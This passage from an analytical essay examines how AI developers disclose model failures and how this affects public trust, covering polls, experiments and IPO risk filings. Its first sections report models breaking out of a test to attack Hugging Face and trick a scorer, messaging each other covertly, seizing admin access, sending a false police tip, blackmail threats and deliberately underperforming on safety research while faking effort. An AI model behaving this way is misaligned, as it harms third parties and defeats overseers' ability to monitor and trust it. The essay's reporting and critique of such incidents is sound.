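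In the announcement, OpenAI thanked Hugging Face for its "rapid and close collaboration" but did not apologise. It did most of what O'Hara O'Connor looks for in an apology by naming the act, promising stronger protections and offering Hugging Face special access to its models for defending itself, but it expressed no remorse.

OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true but could easily mislead. Its staff found the activity on OpenAI's own systems but confirmed its connection to the Hugging Face attack only by talking to the victim.

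The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI also did not say what data its models had reached, how long they had had access or which software they had exploited to escape. It noted that OpenAI's account of the break-in mentioned stolen credentials, while Hugging Face's described a malicious dataset. The August report showed that the models had used both.

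Reactions varied. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Some people saw a confession and others suspected marketing, a split reflected in the headline of SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* On 23 July, two members of Congress cited the attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. However, DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the draft bill was dated 13 July, before either company had said anything publicly.

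The bill would also require companies to report certain serious events, but only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

### Five weeks of partial answers

Like Toner and Schulman, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, wanted more detail. According to Forlini, he posted a 13-point list of things to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters on 23 July that the company was still trying to understand what had happened.

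Hugging Face answered more questions about the attack before OpenAI did. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page technical report with the short update that OpenAI published on 28 July. The report also made it easier to believe OpenAI's earlier claim that its models were trying to solve a test and meant no harm, because the evidence came from the company they had attacked. Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who wrote the report, noted that whenever the models gave a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they chose a setting that only simulates the result.

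In its seven points, OpenAI named for the first time the software its models had exploited and disclosed that the models had also used accounts on four other services. It also corrected its description of the "pre-release model", which it now called an internal research prototype that it had never planned to release. The correction helped OpenAI, since customers might otherwise have expected its next product to include a model involved in the attack.

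In August, OpenAI disclosed that a different internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Astra was therefore more closely connected to the affair than the July statement had suggested, although that statement was still accurate because it concerned only the attack on Hugging Face.

On 5 August, OpenAI staff gave a last-minute talk at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) used a video of the talk to reconstruct events from early May onwards. The public learned that, for weeks before they attacked anybody, the models had been leaving one another messages on an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.

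### The report of 26 August

The full report was 37 pages long. Its most damaging passages describe three occasions when OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem before the attack:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw a model using the message board and noticed some unauthorised internet access.
- **27 June:** a security alert led responders to the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
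- **5 July:** responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its security tests on 7 July. Models were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". This is a cautious description of 27 June, when responders already understood that the models were using the message board to move through the network. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or grasp its significance. The company therefore had the information but failed to get it to the people who needed it. OpenAI did not explain why in the report, and said it was reviewing its processes separately.

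OpenAI also described the incident in two different ways on the same day. In the technical report, it attributed the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and still stated in one heading that such tests took place "in a secure environment". In a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. A customer who read only the first explanation might expect nothing similar to happen soon.

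Outsiders improved the account. OpenAI had invited Redwood and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, to examine the models' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists Greenblatt, who had posted the 13 points, as one of three people who worked at OpenAI's offices over six days.

In July, OpenAI said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. The investigators later told Fortune that the models could already produce the answers, and had broken in mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI agreed in its blog post that most of the models involved already had the right answer. The correction makes the models' behaviour look more deceptive than OpenAI's July account did.

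Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's technical report less detailed than Hugging Face's. It contained no computer code and none of the models' messages, although OpenAI had shown some messages at Black Hat. The lack of messages matters less because OpenAI quoted several in its blog post the same day.

Forlini also complained that OpenAI had not published the prompt, the instructions its researchers gave the models. Delangue's question about where the fault lay is hard to answer without knowing what the researchers had asked for. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about the prompt.

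The subtitle of *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) welcomed the company's transparency but added that "real trust in its people would be better". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week, and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal records.

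### What came out in September

On 7 September, Collins (2026) accused OpenAI of concealing a related incident (*OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*). According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), OpenAI then said on a web page updated on 25 September that it had notified dozens of third parties about unwanted activity by its models. In July, the company had mentioned four accounts used in the attack and "a few" others.

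The numbers may have grown because OpenAI was looking harder. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first treated the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models were resorting to improper strategies to solve hard tasks, which gave it reason to search for other kinds of misbehaviour, such as posting unwanted messages on strangers' websites.

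OpenAI had earlier said that the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data. In the September update, it also reported that models in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and that it was removing users' images from image-hosting sites. Both statements can be true because they concern different activity, but a user who had read the first as a general assurance would have been wrong.

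The most serious omission emerged on 29 September, when the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed senior executives months before the attack to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the story, carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

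OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had special channels for raising concerns, according to a Chinese summary of the story by DoNews (2026). He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and knew it needed to improve faster.

The emails change what kind of failure this appears to be. In August, readers could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's staff had missed the significance of some confusing signals, which would be a competence violation. If executives knew that monitoring was poor and put the release date first, the failure looks more like an integrity violation, which is much harder to repair by apologising. The employees were anonymous, and the published passages show that they warned about weak monitoring but not that they predicted an attack. Even so, the emails help establish who knew about a danger and decided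 to go ahead, which OpenAI's technical report did not.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. By the end of September, there were enough such cases that ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) described other AI companies as having "jumped on the bandwagon".

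On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a broader account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked round a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

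In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The police had good reason to complain even if the tip did no damage. If a detective had taken it seriously, she could have spent two months on a lead that a chatbot had made up. Anthropic was at first unaware of what Claude had done, and it could describe the impact as minimal only after learning that nobody had acted on the tip.

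This disclosure, though, is better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's announcement in July. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and was looking for the culprit, whereas the police might never have connected one message in a spam folder with Anthropic. The timing weakens this evidence somewhat, because by October journalists and state officials were asking developers about this kind of behaviour, which made keeping quiet riskier.

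### A model that did worse work without saying so

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some of the company's own safety research without telling the people who had requested the work. OpenAI's staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles.

The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed essentially the same share of both.

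The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The failure was that it pretended to try. OpenAI also admitted that it had not found the exact cause and that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour.

In this disclosure, OpenAI reported measurements and admitted both failure and ignorance. The disclosure is hard to dismiss as advertising, since few customers want a model that secretly does bad work. Customers could also act on it by checking the model's results more carefully on tasks that might raise ethical doubts. OpenAI itself reported what its staff had noticed, without a newspaper having to uncover it.

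### How the disclosures compare

| | Who spoke first | How long the public waited | What the first account left out | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users | Four days after the release | Testers' doubts before the launch | Withdrew the update and said that doubts could block a launch |
| Claude Opus 4's blackmail threats | Anthropic | No wait: the system card came out with the model | How far such results depend on the model recognising a test | Released the model with stricter safeguards |
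| The Hugging Face attack | The victim | Eight days after the break-in ended | Signs that staff had seen since May, and employees' warnings to executives | Isolated its tests more strictly and monitored models' reasoning |
| The false tip in Philadelphia | Anthropic | At least ten weeks | Not clear | Suspended live internet access in internal evaluations |

A company that discloses a failure quickly usually leaves things out. OpenAI could not have written its August report on 21 July, and Michigan's risk managers also talk to patients before they know all the facts. By contrast, Anthropic could choose when to publish the blackmail test, and OpenAI could choose when to publish its findings about safety research, so both had time to prepare a fuller account.

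It is therefore fairer to judge a disclosure by who eventually supplied the missing facts. OpenAI itself revealed its testers' doubts about GPT-4o within a week. It also published the warning signs its staff had seen before the Hugging Face attack, but only after five weeks. But the public learned about the emails to executives from the New York Times, ten weeks after OpenAI's first announcement.

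OpenAI accepted responsibility most clearly for GPT-4o, when it said that a specific decision had been wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, it wrote more about signals and safeguards than about decisions, and drew lessons for "the entire AI industry". Those lessons may well be useful to other developers, but presenting a failure as an industry-wide problem also makes a company's own part in it look smaller.

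OpenAI's changes are stronger evidence that it took the attack seriously, because some were expensive. It shut down the model most responsible and delayed both its most advanced training runs and the release of Astra. It also started writing rules on who must respond when a model misbehaves, who may stop a test and how to notify the people affected. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, that estimate is for an attack that has already happened, and attacks nobody has thought of are harder to detect.

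None of these reactions measures how much the public trusts AI developers. They came mostly from journalists, researchers, officials and people posting online, who had either a professional interest in the story or strong enough feelings to comment. Some people who called the blackmail test "scary" may have trusted Claude less but believed Anthropic more, while others may have concluded that Anthropic should not be selling the model. Readers can't tell from the word "scary" alone which view a person held.

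## Surveys and experiments on trust in AI developers

Surveys consistently find that few Americans trust AI developers. No poll discussed here measured that trust both before and after the Hugging Face attack, so the surveys do not show whether the disclosures of 2025 and 2026 raised or lowered it. The closest experiments tested how people react to a product's limits rather than to a company admitting them.

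### How much people trust the companies

Anthropic (2026), itself an AI developer, commissioned the largest of these surveys, in which YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The share was higher for every other institution in the survey, including the federal government (20%) and independent experts (43%).

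Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error, not any bias from using YouGov's panel of people who signed up to take surveys. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes polls of panels that anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center put the same question to people it had recruited at random. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate the public's distrust of companies like itself, although its survey also found 71% support for government involvement in AI, which fits the company's policy proposals.

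Polls with better samples also found low trust. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 24% of Americans had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a shop, so it is weak evidence of trust in AI developers.

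The polling company Morning Consult came closest to asking whether developers are candid when it showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about AI companies on 6 May 2026. Only 13% agreed that the companies "are upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products" (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). The other 87% do not necessarily think the companies hide things, because people seem to have agreed with few statements of any kind. Even the most popular compliment, that AI companies make information easier to access, won only 31% agreement. A more revealing result is that 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk.

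| Survey | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Whether they trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used | 15% do |
| Laughlin, March–April 2026 | Whether they trust OpenAI to do the right thing | 32% do, 23% do not, 44% have no opinion |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% do |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Whether they trust the leaders of AI companies | 24% do |

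These figures do not show whether trust rose or fell over time, because each question is about trusting developers to do a different thing, or a different "contract" in Jacovi and Miller's sense. A customer might trust OpenAI to fix a faulty product but not want it to decide how the whole technology develops.

A question's wording can also push people towards an answer. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents in competitive congressional districts agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and use the money to manipulate politics. Those who agreed may have been thinking about addiction, profits or politics rather than dishonesty about a product's faults.

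### Why Anthropic's high ranking does not show that candour pays

Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the May 2026 edition of Axios and the Harris Poll's annual reputation ranking of 100 highly visible brands (Axios, 2026). Anthropic has published alarming results about its own models, so someone who favours candour might credit that openness for its higher ranking.

A dispute with the Pentagon is at least as good an explanation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to lift safeguards that stop the military from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Washington Times (2026) reports that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), supporters of both parties praised the refusal. The pollsters also told respondents that OpenAI had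 signed a deal with the military instead, so the same dispute could have helped one company's reputation and hurt the other's. However, the question described the dispute to every respondent, so the answers cannot show how many people already knew about it when Harris ran its poll.

Turning down a powerful customer is costly and may be good evidence of integrity, but it is not an admission of fault. No one can check whether Anthropic's rank rose after the dispute or after one of its disclosures, because Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026.

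In Morning Consult's tracking for March and April 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI on trust only when people with no opinion were left out. 73% of adults had no opinion of Anthropic, compared with 44% for OpenAI. Among all adults, 17% trusted Anthropic and 9% distrusted it, a gap of 8 points, while OpenAI's gap was 9 points. But 65% of those with an opinion of Anthropic trusted it, compared with 58% for OpenAI.

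The few people who know Anthropic may also view AI more favorably than most people do. Laughlin reports that, averaged across ten AI brands, trust exceeded distrust by 24 points among people earning at least $100,000 and by 8 points among those earning less than $50,000. If Anthropic is better known among high earners, that would raise its trust score even if it had never disclosed anything.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not seem to get much credit for candour either. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found in early October that 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with him, while 6% viewed him favourably and 12% unfavourably. For Sam Altman of OpenAI, the figures were 65%, 13% and 22%. Roughly a third of the people with an opinion of each man liked him. These groups are small, and people can dislike an executive whose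 word they trust, but the results don't suggest that Amodei's admissions have made him popular.

Google's Gemini gained the most trust of any AI brand that Morning Consult tracked over the year to April 2026. Net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, rose by 6 points for Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic, and fell by 2.2 for OpenAI. Timely disclosure probably does not explain Gemini's gain, because Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro so late.

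### Before and after July 2026

None of these pollsters asked about trust in developers both before and after 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role in the attack, so their polls can't show whether the Hugging Face disclosures affected that trust. Quinnipiac did ask in both March and September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm barely changed, from 55% to 53%, but people can expect harm from a technology without distrusting its developers.

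Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the design that would work best. It questioned 1,241 people in February and March, then questioned the same people again between 16 June and 19 July. Comparing each person's two answers makes small changes easier to detect. For example, opposition to new local data centres rose by about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points when the researchers compared the two full samples, but only about 3.5 when they compared each person's answers. However, the second round ended two days before OpenAI's announcement, and neither round asked about trust in developers.

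Polls that autumn showed opinion of AI moving in both directions. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 39% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The September figure alone has a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise may be due to chance. Navigator Research found that the share with an unfavourable view of AI fell from 51% in September to 45% in early October. Between those two polls, OpenAI disclosed that its models had affected dozens of third parties, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had ignored warnings. Other events, such as President Trump's meeting with technology leaders, or chance are more likely explanations for the fall than this news.

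Morning Consult's daily tracking could show whether trust in OpenAI fell after 21 July, although Laughlin's report covers surveys only up to the spring. Even a sharp fall would not show that OpenAI's admission had reduced trust, because many people learned about the attack and the admission on the same day. They might have lost trust because of the attack, and might have lost more if OpenAI had kept quiet and a journalist had named the company a month later.

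### What people say would raise their trust

Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports a survey of 1,000 American adults on 18 August 2026, in which 55% said that a slowdown in AI development would increase their trust in AI models, as did 72% of those who used AI every day.

These answers are predictions about how people would feel, and nobody had to act on them. The survey also described the slowdown favourably, as a way to evaluate each new model more carefully. People might react differently to a real slowdown if it came with job losses at a local data centre or news that a Chinese competitor had taken the lead. Just Capital used a non-random online sample.

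Surveys conflict on whether daily AI users are more likely than other people to want AI development slowed. Just Capital found that 78% of daily users supported slowing or pausing it, compared with 72% of all adults. In late 2025, however, Anthropic found that people who used AI daily both at work and at home were much less likely to want it slowed or stopped. The two surveys defined heavy users differently and took place nine months apart, but the promise of more careful evaluation may also explain some of the difference.

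A stronger test would survey the same people before and after a developer paused, as OpenAI did in 2026. It still would not show how an admission affects trust, because a company can pause without admitting that anything went wrong.

### Showing people what a model gets wrong

Experiments can separate an admission from the events around it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 British adults to judge an AI model that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of skin. The researchers randomly gave people one of five introductions to the model:

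- no example predictions
- examples in which the model was confident
- examples in which it was unsure
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same

All participants then rated 15 predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. The 10% who best estimated the model's accuracy earned an extra £1.50.

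Learning about the model's weakness had no clear effect on people's overall trust in it, after the researchers allowed for differences such as how readily people trusted AI in general. But people who saw examples of the weakness rated individual predictions differently from people who saw none, though not on every measure. This resembles the useful reaction of the hospital staff who, once warned, reread only the handwritten letters. Whether the examples showed a confident model or an unsure one made no difference.

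Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the model's real performance, and the introduction for only about 3% more. But the model performed better on some sets than on others, so this gap could change even if people's trust did not. Someone who rated their trust in every prediction at 70 out of 100 would be 20 points too trusting on a set where the model was right half the time, and exactly right on a set where it was right 70% of the time. In the trust ratings themselves, the cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for another 5.4%, so the two may have mattered about equally.

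*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a smaller, exploratory experiment by a high-school student, tested the standard disclaimers that accompany AI advice. In it, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short texts about money, health or AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and the position of the disclaimer made no clear difference to how much people said it had influenced them.

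That second result proves little, because the question was a poor measure of influence. People rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when they saw no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold.

Some participants commented that the disclaimer showed the AI was honest or aware of its limits, and that they trusted it more as a result. This trust fails Jacovi and Miller's test because the same disclaimer appears under both good and bad answers.

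The researchers wrote the warnings in both experiments, and neither experiment included a developer that risked anything by admitting a weakness. Participants judged a prediction or a text, so the results concern trust in products. If participants had learned that the melanoma model's maker had chosen to publish the model's weakness, they might have thought more highly of the company, or they might have questioned why it was selling the model.

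### People who admit using AI

The best-known recent experiments on AI and disclosure measured trust in people who disclose that they have used AI in their work, not in AI developers. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published these 13 experiments in 2025. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026), disclosure lowered trust in the person who made it, which Schilke and Reimann attributed to reduced legitimacy, meaning that the person's conduct seemed less proper.

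People may judge a developer's admission of a fault by different standards from an employee's admission that a chatbot wrote her report. The employee reveals that she did not do work people thought was hers. People already know that OpenAI makes AI, so when it admits a fault, it reveals something about the quality of its product or its own conduct. A loss of trust in employees who disclose using AI therefore doesn't show that developers should be less transparent.

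The experiments show that a voluntary admission can reduce trust in the speaker, even though making it is honest. A developer might similarly lose the trust of customers who had assumed its model was reliable.

### When one failure lowers trust in every company

A developer's failure may also reduce trust in its competitors. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung studied this kind of spillover in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), using failures in government services. People who learned that one AI system had failed became more doubtful about another, but they generalised less from one human official's failure to another official. The researchers attributed this difference to people thinking of AI systems as more alike than humans are.

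Their studies compared AI with humans, so they do not show whether a developer that admits a failure spreads more distrust than one that hides it. People have also gained much more experience with competing AI products since 2023. In Morning Consult's tracking, seven of the ten leading AI brands lost trust over the year to April 2026, which could mean that distrust of some companies spread to others. Laughlin points instead to a wave of bad news in late 2025 about layoffs, deepfakes and chatbots' effects on mental health. Gemini gained 6 points while Elon Musk's xAI lost 5.5, so at least some people must distinguish between the companies. People who have never heard of Anthropic probably judge it by what they think of AI in general.

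Distrust of one AI developer sometimes justifiably spreads to others. If OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face partly because no developer can reliably predict what its models will do, customers have reason to be warier of every developer. If the main cause was that OpenAI's executives prioritized a release date over monitoring, customers should blame OpenAI first and ask its competitors how they monitor their own tests. A developer that names the cause when admitting a failure would help people decide how far their distrust should spread. Blaming the whole industry would encourage people to distrust every developer equally.

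### The missing experiment

None of this research holds a developer's failure constant and changes only what the developer says about it. Researchers could do so by telling everyone about the hospital that uses a model to summarise letters, then randomly assigning people to one of five versions of the story:

- **Specific admission:** the developer tells the hospital that the model gets 5% of handwritten doses wrong.
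- **Vague notice:** the developer says only that the model "can make mistakes".
- **Exposure, then admission:** a journalist reveals the error rate and the developer confirms it.
- **Exposure, then denial:** a journalist reveals the error rate and the developer disputes it.
- **Secrecy:** nobody mentions the fault.

Comparing the specific admission with secrecy would show how much trust a developer loses by admitting a fault that might never have come out. Researchers could then compare the admission with an exposure to see how much trust the developer gains by disclosing the fault first. They could also vary whether the developer knew about the fault before the sale.

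The experiment would need to measure what people do as well as how much they say they trust the developer. Participants could earn money for every summary they accepted without checking, and lose more for every wrong dose they let through. The researchers would then see whether people started checking the handwritten letters, stopped using the model or changed nothing. Separate questions could measure whether they believed the developer's next claim and whether they now thought worse of other AI companies.

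To find out whether the trust was warranted, the researchers would have to make some of the invented developers more honest than others. For instance, half could disclose every serious fault they knew about, and the other half only the handwriting problem. Participants would get documents that let a careful reader tell the difference. If they trusted both kinds of developer equally, the admission would have increased their trust whether or not the developer was honest.

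A five-group experiment on trust in AI developers would need about 1,800 people, far fewer than took part in the 12-country study of COVID-19 statistics. This estimate assumes an effect like the one in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, where a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs 16 ÷ 0.21², or about 363, people in each group to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups.

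However, people may react differently to a company they have used for years than to an invented one. A real developer could learn more by randomly varying the messages it sends to its customers, as Uber did with its apologies. It could compare two ways of explaining the same fault or test whether a follow-up message helps, but it could not ethically leave half of its hospitals unaware of the wrong doses.

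## What AI developers gain and lose by disclosing

A developer that publicly admits a fault is speaking to investors, employees, competitors, courts and governments as well as customers, and these groups do not all want the same thing. Anthropic had to write for most of them at once in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, which it published on 26 October 2026. US law requires a prospectus to explain the risks of buying the company's shares. Anthropic's explanation took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

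### What Anthropic told investors

In the passage that drew the most attention, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company feared that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. The full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), gives no probability. Elsewhere, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

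According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had already broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also admitted that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

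A business customer could act on these admissions, for example by limiting which passwords Claude can access, but could do very little with the sentence about humanity.

Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Length is weak evidence of unusual candour, because Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words even though its products are not expected to threaten civilisation. The risks a company chooses to mention are more informative. Gizmodo noted that SpaceX said little about public opposition to AI when it sold shares earlier in 2026, although AI was arguably the main source of future revenue in its prospectus. Anthropic named risks that SpaceX had left out despite having similar exposure.

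### Why securities law rewards a long list

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's filing contained a false statement or left out an important fact. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Suing over a risk that the company described clearly is much harder, because the buyers were warned.

Warnings also protect a company's optimistic statements. Under American courts' "bespeaks caution" doctrine, investors usually cannot claim that a hopeful forecast misled them if specific warnings came with it. In 1995, Congress gave listed companies additional protection for their forecasts but excluded initial public offerings, so a company in Anthropic's position depends heavily on its warnings.

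Suppose that leaving out a risk would cost a company $1 billion in damages if the risk came true, and that its lawyers charge $10,000 to write a paragraph about it. The paragraph is then worth adding if the risk has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming true. The law does not require the company to say how likely each risk is, so it may describe a freak accident in the same tone as a near certainty, and readers can't tell them apart.

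The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic's warnings about existential risk carry more weight in its prospectus because the company is legally liable for what it says there. For years, such warnings had done the company little harm and helped its brand. The liability is real, but investors who lose money sue over dangers that a company hid or played down, and rarely over one it exaggerated. Naming extinction in a prospectus therefore probably wouldn't hurt the company much, particularly as investors expect a long list of risks. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such lists are common.

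The law does more to improve statements about the past. A company can mislead investors by saying that something "could" happen when it already has, and a federal appeals court let investors sue both Alphabet and Facebook for this. That gives a company's lawyers good reason to check what has happened before they write "may". Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Readers learn more from the admission that this has happened than from the warning that it may happen again.

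Investors also give a company reasons to play down its problems outside its prospectus. Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on building the most capable models, and that their capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Once its shares trade publicly, publishing an alarming test result could lower their price the same day.

### Whose risks count

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, thinks Anthropic's IPO filing should say more about AI's risks to the public. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), he accepts that the filing covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents, but only as risks to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of "deskilling", in which workers lose abilities they no longer practise. He wants the company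 to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how its products could harm everyone else. Anthropic would have to explain, for instance, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

Chakravorti's main point holds, although Anthropic could reply that a prospectus exists to inform investors. A prospectus would cover a hospital patient who gets the wrong dose only if she might sue or if the story might drive customers away. A reader who treats the 93 pages as a full account of the dangers will therefore miss every harm that the company does not expect to cost it money. However, some of Chakravorti's examples have nothing to do with Anthropic's products, such as the Dutch residents whom a government algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, and he runs the register of AI harms that he recommends as a source for the new document.

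Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance its shareholders' interests against the public's. Delaware, where it is registered, requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort rather than results, so improving the second document's content may matter more than renaming it.

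### Most large companies say nothing

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies had said publicly about AI risks by early 2026. The researchers took the 100 most valuable companies and a random 100 from the next 900, collected 539 annual reports and other documents, and checked them for any acknowledgement of 24 risks. A language model made the initial classifications, and people checked them. Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the top 1,000 is 62%, plus or minus 8 percentage points.

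Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a mining company may have little to disclose about AI. But even companies in sectors that experts judged "extremely vulnerable" to a risk left it out 77% of the time. Companies were no more likely to mention the risks that experts thought most severe than the others. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment, where AI acts against the goals of the people who build or use it. None of the 100 companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power in the hands of those who control it, a risk that Anthropic did acknowledge in its prospectus.

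The sample did not include Anthropic or OpenAI because neither was publicly traded. The study also counted statements rather than precautions, so a silent company may manage its risks well, though Saeri and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

They also argue, without having measured it, that companies that disclose "gain little credit for it, and may even invite criticism". This is plausible because a company that publishes a list of AI risks while most others publish nothing looks like the one with the problems. Under the theory of unravelling, silence should have hurt the other companies more, but it seems to hurt them so little that most choose it.

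### Customers and competitors

Developers have an incentive to describe product faults vaguely or not at all, because disclosure can lose them business, as it did for the developer in the hospital example. An admission may win customers' trust without persuading them to buy, just as health authorities that described a vaccine's drawbacks gained trust without making people more willing to take it. Customers also reward some exaggeration, because claims that AI is dangerously powerful can serve as advertising.

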